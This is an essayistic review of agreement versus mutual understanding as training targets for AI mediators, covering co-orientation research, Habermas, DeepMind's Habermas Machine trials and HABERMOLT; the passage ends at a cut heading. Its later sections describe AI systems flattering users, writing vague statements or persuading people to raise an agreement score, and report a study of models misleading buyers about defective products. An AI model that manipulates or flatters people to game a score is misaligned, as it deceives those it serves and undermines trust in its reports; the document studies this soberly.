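# Agreement and mutual understanding as training objectives for AI

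## What is the difference between agreeing and understanding each other?

A developer can train an AI system that helps people who disagree to aim for agreement or for mutual understanding. Agreement is how close people's own views are. Mutual understanding is how well each person knows what the other thinks and why, and it can be complete even between people who will never vote the same way. The choice matters because training pushes the system towards whatever its developers score. Agreement is easy to score, but flattery, vague wording and persuasion also raise it. Understanding is harder to score, and some of the same tactics can inflate a careless measure of it. Psychologists and communication researchers drew most of the useful distinctions in the 1960s and 1970s, while studying married couples and student opinion, and their work is still the clearest place to start.

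### Two views and two guesses

Suppose a city wants to charge drivers for entering the centre. Asha and Brian each rate their support for the idea from 0 to 10. Asha puts 8 and Brian puts 2, and then each guesses what the other put. We can measure both agreement and understanding by comparing four numbers: Asha's view a, Brian's view b, Asha's guess at Brian's view g_A, and Brian's guess at Asha's view g_B.

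- Agreement is closeness of the two views. It is high when |a − b| is small.
- Accuracy is closeness of a guess to the view it is about. Asha's is high when |g_A − b| is small, and Brian's when |g_B − a| is small.
- Perceived agreement is closeness of a person's own view to that person's guess about the other. For Asha the gap is |a − g_A|, for Brian |b − g_B|.
- Mutual understanding is accuracy in both directions. It is high when the larger of the two errors, max(|g_A − b|, |g_B − a|), is small.

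I use the larger error because an average would let Asha's insight make up for Brian's ignorance, and the understanding would then hardly be mutual. Mutual understanding also requires understanding each other's reasons, which a single mark out of ten leaves out, but positions alone are enough to show that agreement and understanding vary separately.

| | a | b | g_A | g_B | Agreement gap | Asha's error | Brian's error |
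|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree, understand | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agree, misunderstand | 8 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Disagree, understand | 8 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Disagree, misunderstand | 8 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

In the second row, Asha and Brian both support the charge, but each thinks the other opposes it, so they might avoid the subject for years. In the last row they are far apart, but each perceives a gap of only 1. People can also overestimate a real disagreement. If Asha is at 7 and Brian is at 4, but she puts him at 0 and he puts her at 10, she perceives a gap of 7 and he perceives a gap of 6, when the actual gap is 3. Understanding can also be one-sided. Asha may know exactly what Brian thinks because she has canvassed the whole street, while he has no idea what she thinks.

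The quantities aren't fully independent, because a − b = (a − g_A) + (g_A − b). The real difference between Asha and Brian is the difference she perceives plus her error. If both of those are zero, Asha and Brian must agree. If Asha simply assumes that Brian thinks as she does, then g_A = a and her error is |a − b|, so her "accuracy" measures only how closely they agree.

People do seem to guess others' views partly from their own. Cooper (2005), in *The Inter-Experiential Field*, reviewed research on how people think others see them. Those beliefs correlated at .47 to .70 with how people saw themselves, but nearly always below .20 with how the others saw them. These studies mostly concern personality, so the numbers may not carry over to opinions about road charges. For opinions, Cooper points to the well-documented "false consensus" bias, the tendency to overestimate how common one's own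 opinions are.

### Where the definitions come from

The idea of comparing people's views with their guesses about each other's views goes back to *Interpersonal Perception* (1966), by the Scottish psychiatrist R. D. Laing and his colleagues Phillipson and Lee. The book presented a questionnaire, the Interpersonal Perception Method, and used it to compare disturbed and undisturbed marriages. Its main advance was to add a third level. Asha has a view of the charge, a belief about Brian's view, and a belief about what Brian thinks her view is. If Brian understands her, this third level determines whether she knows it.

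In a notation that the psychologist David Kenny (2021) credits to Laing, A(B) is what A thinks of B, and A(B(A)) is what A thinks B thinks of A. The levels nest in the same way when a policy X replaces the person. A(X) is Asha's view of the policy, A(B(X)) is her guess at Brian's view, and A(B(A(X))) is the number h_A, her guess at his guess of her view. Asha feels understood when h_A is close to her own view a. She is right about how Brian sees her when h_A is close to his actual guess g_B.

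A person can also be understood without knowing it. In the third row of the table, Brian correctly puts Asha at 8. If she thinks he has put her at 10, as an extreme opponent of cars, she will keep explaining a point he has already understood.

Errors at this level can also reinforce themselves. Cooper gives the example of an invented couple, Jackie and Jill. Jackie feels intimidated by Jill and doesn't ring. Jill thinks Jackie is confident and can't be bothered to call, so when Jackie finally sends a short text, Jill takes it for pity and ignores it, which confirms what Jackie feared. All the damage comes from their guesses about each other, since neither woman is wrong about her own feelings and they don't disagree about anything.

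Jack McLeod and Steven Chaffee brought the same comparisons into mass communication research as the co-orientation model, and their best-known statement of it appeared in 1973. "Co-orientation" means that two people are attending to the same object at the same time. The model's three measures are agreement, accuracy and congruency, which is another name for perceived agreement. Terms vary across this literature. Kenny calls perceived agreement "assumed agreement", while Purnine and Carey, who applied the method to 76 cohabiting couples, list "understanding" alongside agreement and perceived agreement.

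*Causal Analysis of Coorientation Variables* (Brown, Becker and McLeod, 1976) treats agreement and accuracy as properties of the pair, and the two people may be unaware of both. Perceived agreement belongs to the individual, and it is the only one of the three that a person can observe directly. Asking participants at the end of a mediated conversation whether they found common ground therefore measures perceived agreement, and the case in the last row of the table would score high on it.

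There is some old evidence that accuracy, agreement and perceived agreement separate in real conversations as well as in invented examples. Brown and colleagues cite a 1969 study by Pasdirtz of husbands and wives who held a discussion. Accuracy rose most among couples from pluralistic families, which encourage open talk without pressure to conform. In protective families, which stress obedience, the larger gain was in perceived agreement. In consensual families, which want both open talk and harmony, agreement rose. So a conversation can increase any of the three, depending on the habits people bring to it.

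In 1971, a study at the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked 353 undergraduates for their opinions on a list of issues and how they thought the average undergraduate would answer. Interviewers reached 100 of them again in 1973 and found no sign that two more years on campus had made them better at guessing their peers' opinions. Perceived agreement appeared to come before actual agreement, as though students who thought they shared their peers' views later came to share them. This evidence is suggestive at best, because only 100 students were interviewed twice and the study was not an experiment, but it gives some reason to think that perceived agreement may influence people's views as well as reflect them.

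### The same answer for different reasons

In the first row of the table, Asha and Brian both support the charge and know that they agree. Each divides ten points among their reasons. Asha gives 8 to cleaner air and 2 to the bus services that the money will pay for, while Brian gives 2 to air and 8 to buses. If Asha assumes that Brian's reasons match hers, her guess about his position is perfect, but her guess about his reasons is off by |8 − 2| + |2 − 8| = 12, out of a possible 20. This error has no effect until the council decides to spend the money on road repairs instead. Brian then stops supporting the charge, Asha doesn't, and neither understands the other's choice.

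*Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of disagreement. Divergence is a difference in judgement, measured as a distance, such as the gap between the probabilities that two people assign to a claim. Misalignment is a difference in how two people represent the subject. Researchers usually estimate it by asking people how similar or closely linked various items are, such as gay rights and gun ownership, and comparing their patterns of answers. The paper's main example is Galileo and Pope Urban VIII. Galileo's model put the sun at the centre of the universe and Urban's put the Earth there, yet the two models made nearly the same predictions about where planets would appear in the sky. If asked only for the date of the next eclipse, the two men would have agreed despite their misalignment.

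People can also disagree without understanding why. Two people may both believe that scientific research produces vaccines but disagree about whether the law should require them, because one trusts academic research and the other doesn't. Unless someone asks about trust, their reasons look identical and the disagreement seems inexplicable. Oktar and colleagues consider it common in everyday conflict for people to know that they disagree but be wrong about why.

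Supplying facts can push two people further apart. If Asha thinks an expert is reliable and Brian thinks he is reliably wrong, each new statement from that expert widens their disagreement, though neither is being irrational. Astronomers had a milder version of this problem. Stars look the same size all year, which is what they would expect if the Earth were at the centre, but also if the sun were at the centre and the stars were very far away. Both camps could therefore count the observation in their favour, whereas the phases of Venus could tell the theories apart. A mediator needs to find information that similarly distinguishes between two people's views, which requires knowing how each of them pictures the matter and not just what they conclude.

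Including reasons in the definition creates a problem because reasons are less settled than positions. Oktar and colleagues note that people also infer their reasons from their positions, as when someone finds themselves opposed to something in mid-debate and concludes that they must care about bodily autonomy. Some of the reasons a person gives for a view may therefore be only minutes old. An accurate account of someone's reasons can become outdated during a conversation, even if nobody's position changes.

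### Can understanding stop short of agreement?

One of the most influential theories of communication seems to deny that agreement and understanding are separate. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that speech by its nature aims at agreement. In *Communication and the Evolution of Society*, he describes the goal of coming to an understanding as bringing about an agreement that ends in shared knowledge, mutual trust and "accord with one another".

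The argument runs roughly as follows. Anyone who speaks in earnest makes four claims at once: that the words are understandable, that what they state is true, that the speaker means them, and that saying them is right given the norms the two people share. The speaker implicitly promises to give reasons for these claims if challenged. A hearer understands the utterance by knowing what reasons could make it acceptable. The hearer can then say yes or no, and the two reach agreement if the answer is yes. Lying, threatening and manoeuvring all depend on sincere speech, because they only work on people who expect it.

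The weak point is the step from knowing someone's reasons to accepting them. When Asha tells Brian that drivers ought to pay for the air they pollute, he can know exactly what reasons she would give and still think they don't justify charging a plumber with a van full of tools. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jürgen Habermas* sets out a version of this objection that draws on the philosopher Joseph Heath. The link between meaning and justification is plausible for factual assertions, because understanding one has a lot to do with knowing what would count as evidence for it. But a hearer can understand a claim about what people ought to do without knowing how to justify it, let alone being persuaded by the justification.

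In a reply that concedes a good deal, Habermas came to distinguish weak communicative action, in which speakers raise claims only to truth and sincerity, from strong communicative action, in which they also appeal to norms meant to bind both sides. Fuchs (2026), in *Reason and Communication*, takes the weak kind to aim at understanding and the strong kind at agreement, and concludes that for Habermas communication can end in consensus but need not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear whether the normal use of language, on his theory, includes the goal of agreeing on norms. Habermas's earlier text already contained a distinction that could help reconcile the two sides. There he calls the word "understanding" ambiguous. In its minimal meaning, two people take an expression in the same way, and in its maximal meaning, they also accept that it is right. Mutual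 understanding as defined above is close to the minimal meaning, with reasons added.

The translator's introduction to Habermas (2001) stresses his contrast between a rational consensus and a merely contingent one. A rational consensus is what people would reach if everyone could speak, question and object on equal terms, and only the better argument swayed them. A count of how many people clicked "agree" falls far short of showing this kind of consensus, which matters when judging the Habermas Machine, the AI mediator named after him.

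In *Empathetic Understanding and Deliberative Democracy*, Michael Hannon (2020) asks what political discussion is good for, given a large body of evidence that it often fails to make people better informed. Like-minded groups tend to become more extreme when they talk, and reasons seldom change people's minds on subjects tied to their identity. He answers that discussion can still be valuable if it leads people to understand their opponents. By that he means re-enacting an opponent's thinking, which involves briefly setting aside one's own beliefs, taking on theirs, and seeing why their vote or policy seemed sensible to them. Hannon is explicit that people can understand each other in this way and still disagree.

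Hannon's case for mutual understanding rests mostly on what goes wrong without it. In 1994, about one in six American Democrats and Republicans held a very unfavourable view of the other party. By 2016, 55 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans did. Hannon thinks much of this contempt comes from not understanding what the other side believes, and that people who despise each other can neither cooperate nor learn from one another. He also argues that understanding should often take priority over argument, because people who set out to win tend to become more stubborn.

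He acknowledges that some lives may be too different from one's own to imagine, and that some views may not deserve the effort. Trying can also backfire, because someone who fails to understand a view may conclude that the view makes no sense. Other theorists doubt that imagination is the right tool. Mary Scudder argues that democracy requires citizens to listen, in the sense of giving each other's contributions fair consideration. Sodoma and Sharp (2025) reply in *Beyond Dichotomies* that empathy can help people listen, and that nobody has to choose between the two.

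Discussing whether anyone should try to empathise with terrorists, Hannon concedes in a footnote that it is hard to keep up an empathetic picture of a view without coming to regard it as to some degree appropriate. This is a psychological claim and much weaker than Habermas's, but it also links understanding to agreement. It seems settled that the two are different things, since Habermas's own minimal meaning allows for the difference. Whether people can gain one without moving towards the other is a question for experiments.

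### What changes when a machine pursues the target

To train an AI system to promote understanding, a developer has to turn that goal into a numerical score. The training procedure repeatedly scores the system's outputs and adjusts its internal settings to make high-scoring outputs more likely. People can't rate every output, so developers commonly collect a limited set of human ratings and train a second model, called the reward model, to predict them. Its predictions then serve as the score. For a system that writes statements for a divided group, the reward model might predict how strongly each member would endorse a given draft.

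The score is only a proxy for what the developers want, and it can be treated as quality plus error. If the two are independent, follow bell curves and vary by the same amount, then on average only half of the top-scoring draft's lead over the average draft comes from quality, and the rest comes from error. Searching through more drafts makes that error larger in absolute terms, and if extreme errors are more common than a bell curve allows, error can account for nearly the whole lead. Random errors like these are the less harmful kind, but in practice some errors follow a pattern. If raters score flattering drafts slightly too highly, hard optimisation will favour flattery even though no one intended it to. A score that tracks quality well among ordinary drafts can therefore stop doing so among drafts selected for high scores.

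With people in the loop, a system can also gain points by changing either of the two values being compared. A developer who rewards a small |a − b| leaves open which person changes their opinion, and why. Rewarding a small |g_A − b| has a similar problem, even though it measures Asha's knowledge of Brian's opinion rather than whether she shares it. In the last row of the table, Asha puts Brian at 7 when he is really at 2. Her error falls from 5 to 0 if she finds out what he thinks, but also if the system persuades him to move to 7.

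## What happened when an AI was trained to write statements that groups endorse?

The Habermas Machine is the best-tested system trained towards agreement. Google DeepMind built it to write statements that the members of a divided group would endorse. In its trials, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and groups finished less divided than they started. The trials don't show whether members came to understand each other better, and it isn't clear why their opinions changed.

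### The first version

DeepMind had tried a simpler design two years earlier, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022). People in the UK were put into small groups, and each person typed an opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. The language model Chinchilla drafted 16 consensus statements from those opinions. A reward model then used each member's opinion to predict how much that member would agree with each draft, and the system picked the draft with the best combined score.

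Scores can be combined in more than one way. Suppose the reward model expects four members to rate one draft 7, 7, 7 and 1 out of 7, and to rate another draft 5 all round. The first has the higher average (5.5 against 5), so a utilitarian rule picks it. A rule named after the philosopher John Rawls looks only at the least satisfied member, so it picks the second. Both rules are settings of one formula, in which u_i is the predicted agreement of member i, n is the number of members and α is the aversion to inequality:

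W = [(1/n) Σ u_i^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

At α = 0 this is the average, and as α grows it approaches the minimum. In the tests, the choice of α did not reliably change the average rating or the lowest one. According to the researchers, this is because the statements with the best average already took account of minority views.

More than 70 per cent of the time, participants preferred the system's statements to those of a language model that had only been prompted for a consensus. Group members took different sides on about half of the questions, and in 41 per cent of those cases the system produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. Such agreement does not settle the question. In one example, one of three people supports lower speed limits because of pollution, fuel efficiency and road deaths. The system's statement says the current limits are appropriate, but calls for stricter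 enforcement near schools and more education about fuel and pollution. It includes some of this person's reasons but not their position, so someone could endorse it and still want lower limits.

Bakker and colleagues also tested whether the statements were merely agreeable in general. They sometimes left one or two members' opinions out of the model's input without telling anyone. On a seven-point scale, the excluded members rated their agreement with the resulting statement about half a point lower than the included members did, but both rated its quality about the same. So people agreed with a statement partly because it reflected what they had written.

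### How the Habermas Machine works

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues kept this outline but replaced the combined score with an election and added a round of criticism. A group, usually of five people, spends about 15 minutes on each question.

1. Each member privately writes an opinion of up to 200 words.
2. A generative model drafts 16 candidate statements from the opinions.
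3. The reward model predicts how each member would rank the candidates.
4. A simulated election based on those predicted rankings picks a winner. The machine repeats the last three steps to give the group several statements to compare.
5. Members rate and rank these statements themselves, and a real election picks one.
6. Each member privately criticises the winning statement. The machine writes revised versions, members rank those too, and each member finally chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

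Group members never talk to each other. This setup is based on caucus mediation, in which a mediator meets each party alone before proposing something they might all accept.

The generative model is Chinchilla again, further trained on statements that earlier participants had rated as high quality. The reward model is a much smaller relative, and it learned from the rankings that earlier participants gave after reading several statements on the same question. It gives each statement a score r for each person. Training adjusts the scores to fit people's real choices, using the formula

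P(prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the two scores are equal, the person is predicted to be equally likely to prefer either statement. If A scores 1 point higher, the predicted chance that the person prefers it is 73 per cent, and at 2 points higher it is 88 per cent. The researchers call the reward model "personalised", but they use the same model for every member. It takes as input a member's opinion, plus the critique once there is one, and predicts what a person who wrote those words would prefer.

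In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) credit the simulated election with most of the machine's success at winning endorsement. The team tried replacing the reward model with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far larger and newer model that was prompted but not specially trained. According to *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, Gemini was significantly worse at predicting how people would rank the statements.

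The election favours drafts that few people object to. Suppose the machine has three drafts on the road charge from the previous section, one for the charge, one against it, and one for a charge that exempts tradespeople. The reward model predicts that two members would rank the charge first, the exemption second and no charge last. Two others would reverse that order, and the fifth would put the exemption first and the charge second. The exemption is only one member's first choice, but it beats each rival by three votes to two, so it wins. The voting rule, the Schulze method, always elects a draft that beats every other one head to head, and it has a procedure for cases where none does. It also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

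The simulated election takes place before anyone has voted, and *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the machine infers people's preferences at this point instead of asking for them. If the reward model predicts someone's preferences wrongly, that person has less say over which drafts reach the group. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that this could happen to people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. They suggest letting members see and correct the predictions. The voting rule is also open to question. The machine compares 16 statements at a time, but the range of possible statements is practically endless, and *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) asks what fairness condition such an election should meet in that case.

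### What the trials found

The 2024 experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 or privatise the National Health Service. In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly when asked "do you personally agree with this statement?" The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words to the humans' 105, but its lead in endorsement remained after Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

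The researchers picked the mediators at random from the participants, briefed them, and promised them a generous bonus for every statement that the group preferred. A 12-point margin over motivated amateurs is respectable, but we can't infer from it how the machine would do against a professional mediator.

Criticism improved the statements. Participants chose the revised version over the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time, depending on the cohort. People might prefer whatever they saw last or had worked on, so the team ran a further 50 groups in which everyone wrote critiques but some of the new statements were written without using them. Members ranked the statements that used the critiques above those that didn't.

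The researchers measured division by asking members to rate a position such as "Taxes are too high" before and after the whole session. Their group agreement index is the share of members on one side minus the share on the other. A group of five scores 20 points if it splits three to two, 60 if it splits four to one, and 100 if everyone is on the same side. The index rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three main cohorts. One member joining the larger side adds 40 points, so an eight-point rise is equivalent to this happening in one group out of five, with nobody else moving. In the first cohort, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

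The index is a coarse measure of agreement. It doesn't count a shift from strongly to somewhat opposed, but it fully counts a shift from somewhat opposed to somewhat in favour.

Opinion moved towards the initial majority more often than towards the minority, but not always. About 77 per cent of rounds began with some disagreement. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, depending on the cohort, and the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

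In a separate cohort of 75 groups, members read and rated each other's opinions but saw no group statements. Their group agreement did not change (−0.5 points, well within chance). This rules out some mundane explanations for the main finding, such as people converging because they had spent an hour thinking about the same questions. Tessler and colleagues describe the control as an unmediated exchange of views, which suggests a conversation, but members couldn't reply to each other. They also skipped the critique stage. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the machine does better than letting people talk.

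The AI may not have been necessary for views to converge. When a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, views converged by a similar amount. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that the cause may be the procedure of collecting private opinions and returning a joint text.

### Why did people's views move?

To test whether the machine favoured one side and pulled people towards it, the researchers converted texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. For each question they drew a line from "No, I disagree" to "Yes, I agree" and looked at where each text fell along it. Of the group statements, 96 per cent fell within the range of the members' own opinions. Minority members made up 29 per cent of groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the critiques. Groups that saw more majority-leaning statements were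 no more likely to move towards the majority.

In a harder test, the researchers recruited 200 people, representative of the UK population, for a virtual citizens' assembly. Every group discussed the same nine questions over three weekly sessions. If separate groups all move the same way, either the arguments on that side are better or the machine's statements are biasing them. The researchers found some evidence of a common shift on five questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Support also rose for national pride, a higher minimum wage and net zero, though the evidence for these was weaker. Views on Brexit did not shift. Again, Tessler and colleagues found no sign that groups moved further towards a position when the machine's statements favoured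 it.

Both tests found no relationship, which is decent evidence against a crude political slant. But a text's place on the line is a fairly noisy measure, which makes a real relationship easier to miss. For the members' own opinions, it accounted for only 41 per cent of the variation in their ratings. The tests also measure a statement's position, not the quality of its arguments. A statement could sit exactly in the middle of the group and still present one side's best argument and the other's worst.

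The reward model also can't distinguish statements that represent people's views from statements that change them. DeepMind didn't reward the AI for changing people's later answers or give it a position to promote, but the reward model learned from ratings and rankings that people gave after reading the statements. Suppose Brian, who opposes the road charge, reads two drafts. He endorses one because it sets out his existing worry about plumbers with vans. The other opens with a striking fact about children's asthma that changes his mind as he reads, and he endorses that too. The reward model can learn only that people who write opinions like Brian's tend to like both drafts, so it scores them equally well.

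The machine could therefore become more persuasive without anyone intending it. This pressure was probably mild in the version DeepMind tested, because it only chose among 16 drafts at a time and the model that wrote them had trained on statements selected for quality rather than endorsement. In the 2022 study, the system also scored half a point lower when it left people's opinions out, which shows that representing people affected the score too. As with other flaws in a score, rewarding persuasiveness would matter more under harder optimisation.

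The surveys don't show how much of this happened. After 60.3 per cent of rounds, participants said their view hadn't changed, and after 30.1 per cent they said it had moved closer to the group's. Yet after 66.6 per cent of rounds, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion did. If these figures cover the same rounds, then in at least 26.9 per cent of them a participant reported no change of view but preferred the group's wording. The machine may have put their opinion better than they could, or their view may have moved without their noticing.

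Tessler and colleagues favour a more charitable interpretation, that a good statement of common ground allowed people to change their views. They point out that the more strongly a member endorsed the final statement, the more that member's later rating reflected what the others had thought at the start. But the same pattern would appear if the statement was simply persuasive, or if people had already changed their minds and rated the statement highly because of it.

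A sample session described in the LessWrong explainer shows how much the AI can add. Five people discussed whether voting should be compulsory. The winning statement mainly opposed it and proposed that the government invest in non-coercive ways of raising turnout, which none of the five had suggested. Four of them ended up opposed to fining people who don't vote, and one still dissented. A good human mediator might well have made the same proposal, and the group was free to reject it. Still, it is hard to describe the result as something the five already agreed on.

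### Did members understand each other better?

The 2024 paper and its 2026 follow-up report each member's own view, before and after, and each member's endorsement of the statements. Neither reports what members thought the others believed, so we can't calculate how accurate the members were about each other's views.

The closest thing to a measure of mutual understanding is a set of survey questions in the 2024 paper's supplement. Tessler and colleagues report in 2026 that participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints, and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a particular one. This is encouraging, but people can be wrong about having learned what others think. Participants hadn't read one another's opinions. They had read a statement that usually used "we" for the whole group, so anyone who took it at face value could easily have overestimated how much the others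 agreed.

By the study's main measure, the control cohort became no less divided, even though its members read each other's opinions in full. They had the most direct information about each other and may well have finished with the best understanding of what their group believed.

In *Computation and Deliberation*, a December 2024 essay in Communications of the ACM, the philosopher of technology Henrik Skaug Sætra accepts the study's statistics, but his main objection is that it did not measure whether participants gained more understanding of opposing views or more respect for the people who held them. Without those measurements, he argues, nobody can tell whether the machine helps people deliberate or produces an "illusion of consensus", wording that leaves the underlying tensions unresolved.

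Sætra also doubts that people who write alone to a machine are deliberating at all. He says the machine removes disagreements and emotional reactions, which help people see the values behind a position. He worries that people may examine a text less critically if they think the machine that wrote it is neutral, and the participants did know that an algorithm had written the group statements. These concerns are reasonable, but the essay offers no evidence that people meeting face to face would have understood each other better on the same questions, and the DeepMind trials didn't include face-to-face groups.

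### The critics and the replies

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), goes further and objects to the goal itself. He says that the design makes agreement the necessary outcome of a discussion. The process can't end with the discovery that the parties' positions are irreconcilable, because a machine that returned no agreement would have failed at its task. This fits how the election works, since rankings record only which drafts a person prefers, and five people who dislike every draft will still elect one. Their low endorsement ratings would show researchers that something had gone wrong, but the machine can't report that the group has no common ground.

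Palomo Hernández also argues that the shifts of opinion can't have come from an exchange of arguments, since members didn't exchange any. He attributes them to the machine's "imposition" of a potential agreement, based on its predictions of what people would accept. He is right that something other than direct exchange moved people, and the control cohort supports him. But "imposition" is too strong a word, because most participants reported no change after most rounds, members could criticise and reject the statements they were given, and human-written statements seem to have had the same effect. He acknowledges that he relied on DeepMind's publications because the machine wasn't available to the public.

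He and another critic, Volpe, both say the machine's design is based on a misreading of Habermas, the philosopher it is named after. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe as arguing that Habermas treated openness to consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion, but never said that discussion should be organised to produce consensus.

In their 2024 paper, Tessler and colleagues write that people may endorse a group statement because they think it came out of a fair process, even if it doesn't entirely match their own view. They call this a form of "settled disagreement" and expect people to keep holding different views. In 2026 they added that common ground consists of propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily holding them as deep beliefs. A statement could also report that a group agrees on X and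 disagrees on Y, which would clarify what to vote on or negotiate next. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* had already observed that a different prompt could make the machine highlight areas of disagreement.

This defence works better for endorsement than for the fall in division. If Brian endorses a statement as a fair record of a discussion and still opposes the charge, his disagreement is settled in the researchers' sense. But then his rating of the charge shouldn't change and the group agreement index shouldn't rise, yet the paper presents that rise as one of its main successes. It is also unclear how many participants were judging whether the statement was a fair record, because the endorsement question asked whether they personally agreed. The 2026 paper itself describes the trial statements as expressing shared values in the first person plural,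 so a machine that reports disagreements remains a proposal.

Tessler and colleagues agree with their critics that, without human contact, the procedure does little to build trust, empathy or reciprocity. But they say it lets members be frank without worrying about what the others will think of them. They leave open whether the loss matters for producing a good proposal, and suggest that it depends on the purpose. People trying to resolve a conflict may need trust above all, whereas a committee may mainly need a text. They also concede that a policy people support in principle may fail in practice if those people don't trust each other.

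### What the successors change

The 2026 paper proposes working in layers to handle much larger groups, because a single statement for a thousand people might say very little. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would look for common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, then among the ten clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level. The machine's trials have covered only groups of up to five.

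*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes another successor, a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent users. Michiel Bakker, who worked on both DeepMind systems, is a co-author. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the answers. It then joins discussions on its own, writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks the candidate statements and can add another. The Schulze method picks the winner, as before, but there are no rounds, and the result updates whenever an agent or a user changes something.

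The agent can rank a statement before the user reads it, so a draft can't win by changing the user's mind on the spot. But the agent's endorsement may not match what the user would have said, and the website's records give some reason to worry about this. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were more similar to each other (average similarity score 0.745) than opinions they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Low and colleagues suspect that the language model's own assumptions about a topic were appearing in place of the user's views. If so, part of the agreement among agents comes from tendencies that language models share. The evidence is thin, since only 33 of the opinions came from topic interviews.

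The team also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, with two AI models as judges. The website's method came out as the most representative of the agents' views, but its statements were vague. The judges gave them 2.2 and 1.5 on a five-point scale of how ready they were to put into practice. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. But the judges disagreed about how representative that model's statements were. One preferred them to a plain baseline in 26 per cent of its clear verdicts, and the other in 87 per cent.

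Users can correct anything their agent has written, and the site emails them each week with an action to review. Only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents had ever revised one. A revision doesn't show whether the agent had misrepresented the user or the user had changed their mind, perhaps after reading the winning statement. Low and colleagues suggest asking users which it was.

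## How can a system raise agreement without finding common ground?

A score for agreement usually compares what a system writes with what people accept after reading it. The honest way to raise the score is to find something people already share, or a proposal that suits them all. But a system can also raise it by telling people what they already think, writing something too vague to reject, or changing their minds. There is good evidence that AI systems tell people what they already think and that they can change people's minds. The evidence on vague wording is thinner, and it is unclear how much a system learns to persuade when its developers reward only agreement.

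### Three shortcuts

Asha supports the road charge at 8 out of 10 and Brian at 2. Suppose every statement takes a position s on the same scale, and a reader's endorsement is 10 − |s − v′|, where v′ is the reader's view after reading. If neither reader's view changes, a statement at 5 gets a 7 from each. The system can do better by changing s, making the statement's position vague, or changing v′.

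If the system writes to Asha and Brian separately, it can flatter each of them by praising the charge to her and condemning it to him. Both then give it a 10 while staying 6 points apart. It can also get two 10s with a vague statement like "Any charge should be fair to drivers and good for the city", which fits every position from 2 to 8. Or it can persuade Asha to move down the scale and Brian to move up, and get two 10s for a statement at 5. A good mediator might instead notice that Brian is worried about plumbers with vans, and propose a charge that exempts them. The score doesn't show which of these happened.

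When a single user gives the only rating, flattery is the easiest way to raise agreement. People usually reveal their view in the question, and a system that can simply match that view gains nothing by changing it. Writing a single statement for a whole group limits flattery, because moving the statement towards one member's view moves it away from the view of anyone who disagrees. Vague wording is then the easiest method, provided that raters don't mark down statements with little content. Persuasion is useful when the system can't fit the statement to the reader because something else determines it, such as the facts, a sponsor's position or the views of the other members. Persuasion also takes skill and time, so a strong persuader with ten turns of conversation can gain much more from it than a weak one with a single paragraph.

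A developer could block the first two shortcuts by ignoring the statement and rewarding the system only for reducing |a − b|, the distance between Asha's and Brian's own views. Flattering them separately would then earn no reward. But persuasion would be the only shortcut left, and the system would be rewarded only when at least one of them changed their opinion.

Shortcuts are also more useful when honesty won't achieve the goal. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six leading models in 13,590 scenarios, varying the instructions, the incentives and how useful manipulation would be. They counted it as manipulation when a model distorted, withheld or arranged information so that its target couldn't make an informed decision. In one task, a model sold a product to a buyer who asked five factual questions. Truthful answers could sell a good product but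 not one with known defects. The product's quality had over three times as much effect on how often the models misled the buyer as the instructions or the incentives did. The usefulness of manipulation also mattered most in the two other tasks that rewarded false claims about the world, by a factor of 4 in one and 1.8 in the other. In tasks about the model's own conduct, such as keeping a pledge, instructions and incentives mattered more.

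A mediator mostly makes claims about the world and about what a group thinks, so this suggests that its statements will be least trustworthy where the group has the least real common ground. I wouldn't rely on this heavily, because the difference between the two kinds of task is not statistically significant once the analysis accounts for the small number of tasks (p = 0.106), and none of the tasks was mediation. Models that manipulated most in one task were also no more likely than others to do so in the next, so the absence of manipulation in sales is little evidence of how a model will behave as a mediator.

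### How ratings come to reward flattery

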